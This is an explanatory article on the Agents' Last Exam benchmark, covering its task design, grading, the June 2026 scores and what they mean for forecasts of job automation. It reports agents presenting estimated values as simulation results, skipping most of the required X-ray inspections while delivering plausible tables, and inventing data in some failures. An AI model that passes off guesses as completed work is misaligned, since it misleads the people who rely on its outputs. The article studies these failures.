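# What the Agents' Last Exam results imply for forecasts of AI automating professional work

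## What Agents' Last Exam asks of an AI agent and how it is scored

Agents' Last Exam (ALE) tests how well AI agents do professional work on a computer. An agent here is an AI model that runs in a loop, operating a computer through commands, files and the screen until it decides it is done. A group led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley published the test in June 2026. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks that more than 250 experts supplied from projects they had already finished, including factory simulations, financial filings, film effects and chest X-ray reviews. The best agent that month fully completed about a quarter of the public tasks. Whether that is low or high depends on what the tasks demand and what counts as completing them.

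### The forecast behind the test

Yiyou Sun, a Berkeley researcher and core author of the test, said predictions that "AI agents will surpass humans in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027" were "everywhere", "so, we created this exam to verify this claim", according to PYMNTS's news report *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (July 2026). Snorkel AI, a data company that helped to fund the test and contributed to it, used almost the same wording in its explainer *Agents' Last Exam* (June 9, 2026).

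Neither statement comes with a forecaster's name. In a talk later that month, whose transcript appeared as Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), Sun said that "Anthropic's chief" expected AI to surpass almost all humans at almost everything "shortly after 2027". That is Dario Amodei, whose company makes the Claude models, and the remark goes back to his interview with The Wall Street Journal at Davos in January 2025.

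Amodei was less definite than the later versions suggest. According to The Express Tribune (2025), Amodei first said, "I don't know if it'll be 2027", and then that it could plausibly take longer, though not "a whole bunch longer", before AI systems were "better than almost all humans at almost everything". In the Windows Central quotation, Amodei added that AI would "eventually" be better than all humans at everything, "even robotics". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in an essay a year later, Amodei strongly believed the world would face a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" "within a year or two", with machines that have the ability of Nobel Prize winners in many fields and can build things on their own. Both times, Amodei was speaking of AI progress in general, months before ALE existed.

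In these remarks, the one forecaster Sun pointed to predicted what AI would be able to do by about 2027 or somewhat later, and explicitly expressed doubt about that date. "Between 2026 and 2027" is earlier and firmer. PYMNTS extended the claim to agents replacing human workers across most knowledge jobs within one to two years. AI could become better than people at a job's tasks without replacing the people who hold that job, and a test made of tasks can provide direct evidence only about task performance. Snorkel AI makes the same reservation in its explainer, calling ALE a measure of task completion and "not a direct labor-market forecast".

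### Models and harnesses

Each agent in ALE consists of a model and a harness. The model is the trained AI system, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which takes in text and images and produces the next step. The harness is the software around the model, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. It supplies the tools, manages the memory and runs the loop that calls the model for each step.

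In each turn of the loop, the harness sends the model the task and a record of everything so far. The model replies with either a tool request or a statement that the work is finished. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the record and sends everything back. Long jobs produce more text than a model can take in at once, so the harness removes stale results and summarizes older parts of the record. The same model can score differently in a different harness, so Sun and colleagues report every result for a pair of harness and model, such as Codex with GPT-5.5 or Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7.

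For its main results, Agents' Last Exam gave every harness the command line and the same 14 desktop actions, including clicking, dragging, typing and taking a screenshot. Many earlier agents had only the command line or only desktop actions. Professional work often needs both, and the main tool for 34% of the public tasks is a program with a graphical interface.

### Where the tasks come from

Because the claim is about "almost all jobs," the group started with two US government sources, the 2018 Standard Occupational Classification, which lists 867 detailed occupations, and O*NET, a database of each occupation's tasks and tools. They used a small language model, GPT-4o mini, with a fixed prompt to screen O*NET's 1,016 entries for work within the test's scope, which left 117 occupation codes. They sorted these into 51 fields by what the workers produce, then added four newer fields that the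 2018 classification lacks, for a total of 55 fields in 13 broader domains.

The scope has three conditions: people can produce the work's main output at a computer, the work depends on expertise, and its result can be checked objectively. The first condition removes physical work, so ALE scores have no bearing on nursing or plumbing. This exclusion matters fairly little for testing Amodei's forecast, since Amodei put robotics at a later stage. The third condition also removes desk work that leaves no checkable product. The 117 codes make up about 13% of the detailed occupations in the catalogue, which is a share of job titles rather than of workers. That is far short of almost all jobs, but much broader than the usual tests of agents. By the group's count, SWE-bench, a well-known test of software repair, and OSWorld, a test of desktop use, each reach five of the 55 fields.

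Practitioners submit tasks from past projects that took them days or weeks, along with a description, the input files, the software, the expected output and a proposed grading method. Snorkel AI's explainer lists three standards for admission. The task must be complex (moving a cheetah into a video of an Olympic race qualifies, but applying a colour filter does not). It must also be representative, using the tool that the profession really uses, and verifiable. Reviewers then give verdicts like those at an academic conference, although Sun renamed "reject" to "major revision" to avoid discouraging contributors. Engineers turn each accepted proposal into a runnable task and test it, and a committee of experts finally checks the reference answer and how much deviation from it the grading allows.

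Some tasks differ from the real work because their results must be verifiable. In the talk, Sun gave the example of game design. No script can grade an original role-playing game, so the group asks the agent to rebuild a specific existing game in a new engine and compares the two frame by frame. Rebuilding a game takes some of the same skills as designing one, but the agent doesn't have to decide what to make, which is part of a designer's job.

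By the October 2026 revision of the paper, the pool held 960 workflows and 1,490 task instances. A workflow is a type of job with its own scoring script, and an instance is one concrete case of it. The workflow for programming a metal-cutting machine, for example, has 18 instances, each with a different workpiece. The group publishes only about a tenth of the pool, and the reported scores come from that public set. The first version of the set (v1) had 152 tasks. The later version, described in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, has 122, and scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. The group plans to retire some public tasks and bring in private ones about every six months, so that a developer who has tuned a model to the current tasks gains little on the next set.

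### One run from start to finish

Every task is a short program with three functions, called load, start and evaluate. The load function specifies the description the agent will read and the kind of machine the job requires. The start function prepares that machine, a virtual computer in Google's cloud, by copying in the files and opening the software. Most tasks get four processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory, roughly what an ordinary laptop has. Rendering and simulation tasks also get a graphics processor.

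The machine has four folders. The agent reads its materials from the input folder, finds the installed programs in the software folder and saves its work to the output folder, the only one it is allowed to write to. The reference folder holds the expert's answer, which the agent cannot access during the run. Anyone who wants to download these answers must apply on the page *Agents Last Exam — Reference (Ground-Truth) Data* and wait for manual approval, while the task descriptions and input files are open to everyone.

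The agent then looks at a screenshot, a file or the output of a command, takes an action, and looks again. It can mostly choose its own method. Sun described biology tasks that agents passed by reading the underlying files from the command line instead of using the 3D brain viewer.

A run ends when the agent treats the task as finished, or when the harness stops it after five hours. The projects took experts days, but only 3.8% of the runs in the paper reached the limit, so lack of time explains few of the low scores. Far more often, the agent stopped on its own with the work incomplete or wrong. A typical run by a leading agent cost $3 to $10 and took from tens of minutes to hours. However the run ends, the evaluate function compares the contents of the output folder with the reference and returns a number from 0 to 1.

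### How a run becomes a score

The comparison depends on the type of product. A short answer must match exactly, figures in a table must fall within a set tolerance, and a program must run correctly on test cases the agent has not seen. For three-dimensional shapes, the script measures distances between surfaces.

Most scripts put one or more gates in front of this comparison. A gate is a yes-or-no condition that sets the score for the whole task to zero if the work fails it. The metal-cutting workflow shows how the parts fit together. The agent writes instructions for the machine, and the gate is whether the cutting tool would collide with anything. If it would, the score is 0. If not, the script simulates the cut, samples 10,000 points on the finished surface and computes

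score = 0.70 × f(0.3 mm) + 0.30 × f(2.0 mm),

where f(d) is the share of points that lie within distance d of the reference shape. Suppose 80% of the points are within 0.3 mm and 95% within 2 mm. The score is then 0.56 + 0.285 = 0.845. With one collision, the same shape earns nothing.

Code alone grades 93.2% of the workflows, according to the group's count of its open-source tasks. In the other 6.8%, mostly rendered scenes, animation and similar creative work, a language model answers narrow questions, such as whether two screenshots show the same game map, and code adds up the answers. Snorkel AI's description of the graders as deterministic is therefore right for most tasks but not all. Agents also can't always choose their own method. One sound-design task has a pass/fail check that requires a screenshot showing real work in audio software, and an agent that made the same sound with a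 script would fail it.

Two summary figures come out of all this. The full pass rate is the share of tasks on which the agent earned full credit. The mean score is the average credit per task with partial credit counted, which the group prints on a scale of 0 to 100. For N tasks with scores s₁ to s_N,

full pass rate = (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

mean score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N.

An agent's mean score is always at least as high as its full pass rate, and can be much higher. An agent that does a quarter of the tasks perfectly and gets zero on the rest scores 25 on both measures. An agent that earns 0.9 on every task has a mean score of 90 and a full pass rate of zero. An employer might prefer the second agent if someone is available to correct its work, and the first if nobody is.

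The group also sorts the public tasks into three tiers, partly to let others run a cheaper portion of the test. In v1 they looked like this:

| Tier | Tasks | What the group put in it |
|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | Work that leading agents of mid-2026 could partly do |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | At least one task from each of the 55 fields |
| Last-Exam | 38 | The hardest work, on which most agents fully passed nothing |

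The tier counts add up to 160 because some of the 152 tasks are in two tiers. The Near-Term and Last-Exam tiers are defined by how agents performed, not by how long the work takes a person, so a score near zero on the Last-Exam tier partly reflects how its tasks were selected. Sometimes tasks in different tiers differ only in the amount of work. For example, extracting the names of key technical staff from 300 Chinese company reports is a Full-Spectrum task, while doing the same for 1,500 reports is a Last-Exam task.

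### Two tasks in detail

Sun and colleagues describe several individual runs, all by Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. One run was on a Last-Exam task from manufacturing. Before a factory cuts an expensive steel mould for a plastic part, engineers simulate how the molten plastic will fill it, cool and warp. The agent receives a project in Moldex3D, a professional program for such simulations, with the geometry of a four-cavity mould already in place. It also receives a file of process settings and an empty results template. It has to enter the settings, run the filling, packing, cooling and warping analyses, and record the pressures, clamping force, cycle times, volume and weight in a results file.

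The gates here are lenient: the file must exist, be readable and contain some values. After that the script checks each number against the result of the expert's own simulation and allows a deviation of 1%. The agent found its way through the program and set up the simulation properly. It then handed in a file in which some of the numbers were its own estimates and had not come from a completed simulation. The score was 0.476. That run adds nothing to the full pass rate and nearly half a point to the sum behind the mean score, although an engineer who could not tell the estimated values from the simulated ones would have to run the job again. (Sun said in the June talk that no agent scored above 10% on the manufacturing workflow that includes this step. That cannot be true of every task in it, given this run.)

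In the other example, from music, the agent gets a recording of an orchestral piece and must write it out for 27 instruments, at a given tempo, in Dorico, a music notation program. It must deliver three files: a printable score as a PDF, a MIDI file (a digital record of which instrument plays which note, and when) and a screenshot of the score open in notation software. If any file is missing, the task scores zero. Otherwise, the script grades the transcription on pitch (30% of the credit), rhythm (30%), dynamics (20%), instrument assignment (10%) and page layout (10%).

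The agent found a matching Dorico project and exported the MIDI file. The group could not confirm that it had produced the PDF or the screenshot, so the score was 0. The zero is fair in one respect, because a client who had ordered sheet music would not have received any. But an agent that submitted nothing would also score 0, and the script stopped at the gate without comparing the notes in the MIDI file with the reference.

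## The June 2026 scores

Codex with GPT-5.5 had the highest full pass rate of the agents tested in June 2026, earning full credit on 24.0% of the public tasks. It fully passed 38.1% of the tasks in the Near-Term tier, 22.7% in the Full-Spectrum tier and none in the Last-Exam tier. Claude Code with Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model at the time, fully passed 22.0% of the tasks overall, with 34.3%, 20.9% and 0.0% in the same three tiers.

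The table shows the six best pairs of harness and model in the main comparison by Sun and colleagues. Each cell gives the full pass rate in percent, followed by the mean score out of 100 in brackets. The figures come from the October revision of the paper, except Codex's overall mean, which comes from a copy of the leaderboard in The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*.

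| Harness and model | Near-Term (67 tasks) | Full-Spectrum (55) | Last-Exam (38) | All 152 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 38.1 (64.7) | 22.7 (36.0) | 0.0 (11.2) | 24.0 (42.8) |
| ALE-Claw, GPT-5.5 | 32.8 (67.4) | 23.6 (41.1) | 2.6 (12.8) | 23.0 (45.8) |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5 | 34.3 (63.4) | 20.9 (34.1) | 0.0 (5.2) | 22.0 (40.5) |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 32.1 (60.8) | 20.0 (32.7) | 2.6 (10.7) | 20.7 (39.6) |
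| Cursor, Composer 2.5 | 34.3 (61.1) | 18.2 (30.8) | 0.0 (8.8) | 20.4 (38.5) |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.9 (61.2) | 20.0 (37.6) | 2.6 (11.4) | 20.4 (41.8) |

Cursor is a coding tool that can run several companies' models, and Composer 2.5 is its maker's own. ALE-Claw is the Berkeley group's harness. The group took OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant, removed features that a single test task doesn't need, such as scheduled prompts and plug-ins, and rewrote the rest in Python. This plain harness finished one point behind Codex, which suggests that a strong model needed fairly little around it to reach the June scores. (Its makers also built the test, so they knew better than anyone what the tasks demand.)

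Only three tasks separate first place from third, too few to treat the order as settled. Each of the 152 tasks is worth about 0.66 percentage points, so 24.0% is 36.5 tasks, 23.0% is 35 and 22.0% is 33.5. The half tasks presumably come from averaging repeated runs, which the group did for some pairs.

The overall pass rate also depends on the mix of task difficulties. The public set includes the whole Last-Exam tier, while the unpublished pool has proportionally more Near-Term tasks. In the group's run on the full pool, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 passed a larger share of tasks than the 13.2% it passed on the public set. Codex would probably also have scored above 24.0% on a public set with the same mix as the pool.

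Even so, ALE was far harder for these agents than more familiar benchmarks. Codex with GPT-5.5 passes 82% of Terminal-Bench, a set of about 100 command-line tasks, but it passed only 23.3% of the 105 public ALE tasks that don't require a graphical desktop. Its pass rate on the whole ALE set was almost exactly the same, so difficulty with desktop programs can't be the main reason for its low overall score.

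The Fable 5 result comes from two models. Anthropic screened every prompt to Fable 5 for questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or AI engineering, and Claude Code sent flagged prompts to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. This affected about 35% of the ALE tasks, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch. The switch could happen mid-task, and Claude Code recorded it only in a separate log entry.

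Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, close to the article's 23.8% for Codex with GPT-5.5. It passed 17.6% of the diverted tasks, not far above the 15.8% that Claude Code with Opus 4.8 scored on the public set. If 35% of tasks were diverted, the two rates would average 21.0%, not 22.0%, and the article does not explain the difference. The 22.0% fairly reflects what a customer could get from Fable 5 in June, but it probably slightly underestimates what the model itself could do.

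### Full passes and partial credit

On the Near-Term tier, partial credit lifted the mean score of Codex with GPT-5.5 to 64.7, against a full pass rate of 38.1%. If m is the mean score and p the full pass rate, both written as fractions, the average credit on a task without a full pass is

(m − p) / (1 − p).

For Codex on the Near-Term tier, this is (0.647 − 0.381) / (1 − 0.381), or 0.43. The same calculation gives 0.17 on the Full-Spectrum tier and 0.11 on the Last-Exam tier. As the tasks get harder, Codex completes fewer of them and makes less progress on the ones it doesn't complete.

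The Near-Term average of 0.43 could come from many half-correct products, or from some near misses mixed with zeros from failed gates.

The choice of measure also changes the ranking. By mean score, ALE-Claw comes first with 45.8, and Cursor with Claude Opus 4.7 moves up to third, ahead of Fable 5. The choice matters even more in comparisons between months. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the newsletter of the Berkeley centre that co-leads the test, reported in July that Codex with the new GPT-5.6 Sol had an average score of 53.6 and a full pass rate of 30.6%. Comparing that average score with June's full pass rate of 24.0% would suggest that performance had more than doubled, when the full pass rate had risen by 6.6 points.

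### Why several figures circulate

The first version of the paper, dated June 5, reported a full pass rate of 26.2% for the best agent and an average of 2.6% on the hardest tier. Snorkel AI's explainer, published four days later, also put Codex with GPT-5.5 at "roughly 26%". The October revision reports 24.0% for Codex with GPT-5.5 and an average below 1% on the hardest tier. The lower Codex figure appeared before October, since the leaderboard that The Executive Brief copied already showed 24.0% when Fable 5 was a new entry.

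The drop from 26.2% to 24.0% amounts to about three tasks. Averaging several runs instead of using one, or repairing a few tasks or grading scripts, could account for the difference. The task set may also have changed slightly, because the revised paper has 152 public tasks in its main text but still has 150 in an appendix. The harness and model stayed the same, so the drop is not evidence that agents got worse. The newer figure is the better one to quote, though both are about a quarter.

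The change on the hardest tier is larger in proportion, and easy to misread. That tier has 38 tasks, so one task is worth 2.6 points. In the revised results four pairs passed exactly one task each: ALE-Claw, Cursor and Droid (another coding harness) with GPT-5.5, and Cursor with Claude Opus 4.7. All the others passed none. Averaged over the 16 mainstream pairs, that is

(4 × 2.6%) / 16 ≈ 0.7%,

which is the "below 1%" in the revised abstract. An average of 2.6% would require one pass per pair, four times as many as the revised results contain. The number 2.6% therefore has two meanings. In the June version it was the average for the tier, and in the October version it is the best that any single agent did.

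Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist listed last on the paper, has said that every frontier agent tested scored 0% on this tier. That is true of 12 of the 16 harness-model pairs in the revised results, including Codex with GPT-5.5, Claude Code with Fable 5, and every other pair in which one company made both the harness and the model. It isn't literally true of the other four, which each completed one task. Those four ran on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both frontier models in June.

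On the Last-Exam tier, Codex fully passed no tasks and had a mean score of 11.2, while ALE-Claw fully passed one and had a mean score of 12.8. The mean is more informative than the pass rate here because there are so few tasks and passes that completing one more task raises an agent's pass rate from 0% to 2.6%.

### Results by field

To compare fields, Sun and colleagues averaged the mean scores of Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 over the harnesses that ran them. Both models did best in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, with scores of roughly 55 to 85. Business and legal work followed at about 50 to 55. Education came last, below 25. They left out transportation because they had too few tasks in that field.

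The group offers two explanations for the order: the models may be more capable in some fields than others, and their training probably included far more practice with tools in work close to programming than in specialised professions. The second fits mathematics well, but it fits agriculture and environment less obviously, unless those tasks are largely data analysis that an agent can do in code.

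The 152 tasks are spread over 13 domains, about a dozen in each, so one or two very hard workflows can pull down a domain's average. There is some evidence that the differences between domains are more than an accident of which tasks were selected. For Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, Agents' Last Exam reports a correlation of 0.89 between each domain's pass rate on the public set and its pass rate on the full pool, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Domains that were hard in the public set were therefore mostly hard in the full pool too, at least for that agent.

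Agents can score well on average in a field without being able to do its hardest work. The Last-Exam tier includes laying out a circuit board, checking merger documents for consistency, reconstructing a CT scan from a limited range of angles, and designing a trajectory for a spacecraft with a low-thrust engine. An agent might earn half the credit in business and legal work from the routine tasks and still fail the check of the merger documents.

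### Models, harnesses and cost

The group concludes that the choice of model mattered about three times as much as the choice of harness. When all models ran in the OpenClaw harness, full pass rates ranged from 4.3% for xAI's Grok 4.3 to 21.1% for GPT-5.5, a spread of 16.8 points. The spread was 4.9 points across five harnesses running GPT-5.5 and 7.2 points across three running Claude Opus 4.7.

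That conclusion is weaker than it looks. The comparison includes many more models than harnesses, and some of the models are much cheaper than the leaders, both of which widen the range of scores across models. GPT-5.4, which the group ran in three harnesses but left out of the harness comparison, doesn't fit the pattern. It passed 20.5% of the tasks in OpenClaw, 11.8% in ALE-Claw and 7.2% in Codex. The gain from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 is 0.6 points in OpenClaw but 16.8 points in Codex. When one model scores higher on ALE than the last, part of the gain can come from a better fit between the model and its harness.

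Costs also vary widely around the averages of $3 to $10 per run. The next table shows the total cost of running the same six pairs on the three tiers, at the prices developers charge for access to their models. The totals count a task twice if it is in two tiers, which makes 160 task places. The last two columns divide each total by those 160 places and by the number of full passes among them.

| Harness and model | Total hours | Total cost | Cost per task | Cost per full pass |
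|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 390 | $570 | $3.56 | $15 |
| ALE-Claw, GPT-5.5 | 51 | $326 | $2.04 | $9 |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5 | 213 | $2,402 | $15.01 | $70 |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 91 | $180 | $1.13 | $5 |
| Cursor, Composer 2.5 | 260 | $87 | $0.54 | $3 |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.7 | 78 | $2,012 | $12.58 | $63 |

Scores had little relation to cost or running time. Fable 5 cost almost 28 times as much as Composer 2.5, and its pass rate was 1.6 percentage points higher. ALE-Claw cost 3.6 times as much with Claude Opus 4.7 as with GPT-5.5, and its mean score was 5.3 points lower. Codex took more than seven times as long as ALE-Claw with the same model. Its full-pass rate was one point higher, but its mean score was lower. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 took 466 hours, an average of almost three hours per task, and had a mean score of 37.2.

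These comparisons are between different products with different prices, so they don't show what would happen if one agent could use more computing on the same task, for instance to check its work or try again. That makes them weak evidence that extra computing is useless. Runs that reached the five-hour limit provide only limited evidence about the effect of more time. On the Last-Exam tier, 6.4% of runs reached the limit, about twice the rate on the other tiers, and their mean score was 1.3, against 7.0 for the rest. Most were probably nowhere near finished, though some might have scored higher with another few hours.

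The cost per full pass is also lower than what an employer would pay for a finished piece of work, because it excludes the time a person would need to work out which quarter of the outputs are right. In the test, a script with access to the expert's answer checked them for almost nothing.

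## The view that job-ready agents are still far off

Dawn Song, who co-directs the Berkeley centre behind ALE, has written that agents are already useful but not yet truly job-ready. Song is also Meta's new vice president for AI research, according to *Meta's New AI Research Chief Says AI Agents Must Prove Real Value* (Jungco, 2026), which reports Song's view that agents must prove they can complete useful real-world work.

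Sun was blunter in the June talk at Snorkel AI, saying agents were "nowhere near reliable on the professional workflows ALE covers". Sun would have preferred to call the test "Agent's First Exam", because it was a first real attempt to measure what experts do and "definitely not the last". Snorkel AI introduced the talk with its own view that agents are "further from that bar than leaderboards imply", meaning the bar of doing work that matters economically. Snorkel AI may be right, but as a data company it stands to gain if AI developers decide they need more tasks made by experts.

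These statements all describe what agents could do in mid-2026. "Far off" can also mean many years away, and some press coverage leaned toward that meaning. The summary line of the PYMNTS article read, "AI agents were supposed to be taking over jobs by now," and the article added that the promise "didn't hold up" against real work. In *Afraid of Losing Your Job to AI?*, published in Hebrew on the Israeli news site ynet, Kahan (2026) told worried readers that the study should reassure them and that it cast doubt on promises of autonomous agents replacing workers. Not all the coverage focused on jobs. In *Surprise upset*, written for VentureBeat, Franzen (2026) put the contest between GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 in the headline.

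PYMNTS and Kahan both present the pass rate as a share of all 1,500 or so tasks, but it covers only the public tenth of them. The bigger problem is that the predictions Sun wanted to check were for "between 2026 and 2027", and about 17 months of that period were left when PYMNTS published its article on July 24, 2026. The June scores show only that the predictions had not come true yet.

### Why a quarter of the tasks is not a quarter of a job

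The case for the view starts with what an employer pays for. Someone who orders a legal filing or a machine part needs all of it, and a filing with one wrong figure can be worse than no filing. In June the best agent delivered all of it about a quarter of the time, and never on the hardest tasks. (PYMNTS gives Codex 8.6% on the hardest tier, a figure from the paper's first version that fits three passes out of 35. The revised paper gives Codex none.)

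Most jobs also string deliverables together. Sun described a sequence from manufacturing in which an engineer turns a flat drawing into a 3D model, simulates how plastic will fill the mould, and then programs a cutting machine so that it never collides with the part. Suppose an agent gets each of three such steps fully right 38.1% of the time, which was Codex's rate on the Near-Term tier, and that success on one step has no bearing on the next. It would then get the whole sequence right

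0.381³ ≈ 5.5%

of the time. The real figure would probably be higher, because an agent that can do one step in a field is more likely to manage its neighbours. But the arithmetic is unforgiving even for good agents. At 90% per step, about 27% of the sequences would still go wrong somewhere.

A person can catch the errors, and this is where Song's distinction between useful and job-ready becomes fairly precise. Let w be the hours a person needs to do a task by hand, c the hours needed to check an agent's attempt, and p the share of attempts that are right. If the person checks every attempt and redoes the bad ones from scratch, the average cost in working time is

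c + (1 − p)w,

which is less than w only if c < p × w. For a 20-hour task and p = 0.24, checking has to take less than 4.8 hours. Plenty of work meets that condition, so an agent that fails three times in four can still save time, and more if the person can repair a bad attempt instead of starting over. But somebody is still in the job. To take that person out, an employer would need p to be so high that the remaining errors could go to the client unseen.

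The condition is harder to meet when the errors are hard to find. UCLA Faculty Association's *No Grade Inflation at Berkeley for AI* (2026) reprints part of a student newspaper's interviews with contributors to the test. Benjamin Liu, a Stanford doctoral student in computer science, was less worried about the pass rate than about how agents fail: "They often produce an answer that looks completely plausible but is subtly wrong". Liu added that in science, someone might build on such an answer.

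In one run that Sun and colleagues describe, for example, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 had to review nine chest X-rays. On each, two readers had drawn different boxes around what they took to be collapsed lung tissue. The agent had to look at every image in a medical viewer, pick the better box and fill in three tables. It delivered all three tables, covering all nine cases, but scored 0.333. Its log shows detailed inspection of only a few images, after which it chose boxes from their coordinates and rules of thumb. A hospital would have found nothing wrong with the tables' format, and could have found the bad choices only by reviewing the X-rays again, the task it had given the agent.

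Based on the scores, PYMNTS advises giving agents narrow, well-defined tasks and leaving the judgement to employees, which fits this arithmetic better than its headline does. It also cites its own surveys, which found that close to 7% of US finance chiefs had agents working in live finance operations and another 5% were testing them, mostly on repeatable tasks with clear rules. One would expect those numbers if agents were useful but not job-ready, but also if finance departments were cautious about any new product, so they are only weak evidence that job-ready agents are far off.

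### What 82% on Terminal-Bench was worth

Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 82% of tasks on Terminal-Bench but 23.3% of ALE's command-line tasks. This gap is the best evidence in ALE against relying on high scores from other tests, which people who expect job-ready agents soon often cite.

The gap with Terminal-Bench remains large without the Last-Exam tier, which has the hardest tasks. Within the command-line set, Codex passed 37.2% of the Near-Term tasks and 19.0% of the Full-Spectrum tasks. Even the Near-Term rate is less than half the Terminal-Bench rate.

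Terminus, the harness built by the makers of Terminal-Bench, did not help either. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it passed 11.9% of the command-line ALE tasks, while Claude Code passed 16.7%.

The two tests differ in several ways. By the ALE group's classification, Terminal-Bench tasks take minutes to hours and involve six of the 55 fields, and the test's curators wrote them. ALE tasks take hours to weeks and come from practitioners' finished projects. Terminal-Bench is also older, so developers have had longer to train for its kind of task. In the talk, Sun said that laboratories usually adopt a well-defined test, collect training data that improves their results on it, and announce a record. Some of the 82% may come from such training.

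Under any of these explanations, an agent that scored 82% in June 2026 could do far less than 82% of somebody's computer work, so an employer choosing an agent then did not need to know which was right. A forecaster does. If the gap exists because long professional projects require something that current models lack, it could last. If it exists because developers had worked on one kind of task and not the other, it could narrow, since they can now work on the other.

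Results on other tests give some indication of which agents will do better on ALE, but very little indication of how well they will do. Asked whether ALE's rankings agreed with those of other tests, Sun said that the top group, GPT-5.5 and Claude Code, was the one people would expect, and that the next group, with models such as Kimi and DeepSeek, also broadly matched.

### How one agent failed

A single deep cause behind the failures would strengthen the case that job-ready agents are still far off. Sun and colleagues looked for causes in the public tasks that Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 failed, using AI models for both steps of the analysis.

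In the first step, OpenAI's Codex read the records of each failed run: the log of the agent's actions, the event traces and the output of the scoring script. It did not read the full transcript because that would have cost too much. It then wrote a short report on what the agent did right and wrong and how the script scored the run. It had to cite a specific file and field for every claim. In the second step, an older model, GPT-4o, read each report and assigned the failure to one category. The analysis left out runs that failed for lack of time or computing resources.

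| Category | Share of failures | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | 47% | Wrong strategy (30%); stopping early or not producing a required file (17%) |
| Understanding | 31% | Missing expert knowledge (25%); invented data or results (6%) |
| Execution | 22% | Wrong output format (10%); bugs and calculation errors (8%); trouble with graphical programs (4%) |

The paper's main text combines the top two categories, which make up roughly three quarters of the failures, and concludes that the "dominant bottleneck is domain knowledge rather than execution capability". The appendix doesn't support this. GPT-4o's instructions defined an approach failure as one where the agent understood the domain but chose the wrong plan, and a wrong strategy as one that ignorance of the field does not explain. Only the 25% in the second row are failures for lack of expert knowledge. Even that count is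 generous, because GPT-4o was told to use the label whenever an expert in the field would have avoided the mistake, and an expert would avoid most mistakes.

The group could reasonably answer that the categories overlap. According to the main text, agents that don't know a profession's software fall back on improvised scripts, and GPT-4o could easily have labeled such a run as wrong strategy. The X-ray run is also ambiguous. The agent's decision to stop looking at the images sounds like a bad plan, but it could also reflect a lack of professional knowledge, since a radiologist would have known not to do that. The published method doesn't include a human check of the labels, so nobody knows how often a person would have put a case in a different category. The shares are best treated as rough estimates.

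These failures also come from only one agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, which passed 13.2% of the public tasks and ranked eleventh among the 16 mainstream harness-model pairs. The same model passed 20.4% in Cursor, so some of the failures probably came from the harness or its fit with the model. An agent that passes more tasks may fail the rest for other reasons.

The disagreement between the main text and the appendix matters because their diagnoses suggest different waits for job-ready agents. Zhenglu Li, another contributor to the test, blamed the low pass rates on a shortage of people from different disciplines working to train AI models, according to newspaper excerpts reprinted by the UCLA Faculty Association. If Li and the main text are right, progress has to come one profession at a time, as developers pay experts to supply examples. That sounds slow, although a university-led group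 got tasks from more than 250 experts, and the large AI companies have far more money to spend. If the appendix is right, much of the trouble is more general. Giving up early, leaving out a file and saving it in the wrong format together account for 27% of the failures. These problems aren't specific to law or radiology, so fixing them could raise scores in many fields at once. Neither diagnosis shows that the wait will be long, and the appendix's, which is better supported, looks somewhat less favourable to the view that job-ready agents are still far off.

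### Whether agents are far from human level

The phrase "far from human level" comes from the headline of a 2026 College Fix article. The published ALE results cannot support it because they include no human pass rate, only results for pairs of harness and model.

Each task began as a practitioner's finished project, so a human has completed every task once. But that person's work became the answer key, or the basis for it, so it can't provide a human pass rate. Measuring one would require a second engineer or accountant to attempt each task with the same written description, files and machine as the agent, and with no colleague to ask. The same script would then grade their work. The expert committee's review of each task should remove the worst traps, but it does not show how often another competent professional would get full credit.

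There are reasons to think professionals would score well below 100% on these tasks. The mould-filling task allows only a 1% deviation from the expert's numbers, and the orchestral task gives zero for a missing screenshot. The X-ray task uses cases on which two readers disagreed, and a third might not match the answer key on all nine. Agents also get five hours for work drawn from projects that took days or weeks. Many professionals would hand in something incomplete under that limit, though they would presumably do much better with unlimited time.

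How to interpret Codex's 24.0% depends heavily on the pass rate of human professionals, which the results don't include. If professionals passed 95% of the tasks under the same rules, June's best agent had about a quarter of their success rate. If they passed 50%, it had almost half. It seems very unlikely that people trained in these jobs would do as badly as the agents did, particularly on the Last-Exam tier, so it is safe to describe the agents as "below human level". Describing them as "far from" it is a guess without the professionals' pass rate.

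The Remote Labor Index, a test built on real freelance projects, compares AI agents with human professionals, which ALE does not. Human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with one made by a paid professional, and the score is the share of AI deliverables that are at least as good. The best score in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* was 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5. This is better evidence than ALE's pass rate of how agents compared with professionals in mid-2026, and it also suggests that job-ready agents are still far off.

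### From "not now" to "not soon"

There is strong evidence that agents are not job-ready now. Agents failed most of the tasks, they failed in ways that a client might not notice, and their success on an easier test had given a misleading impression. But the June scores are not enough to show that job-ready agents are still far off.

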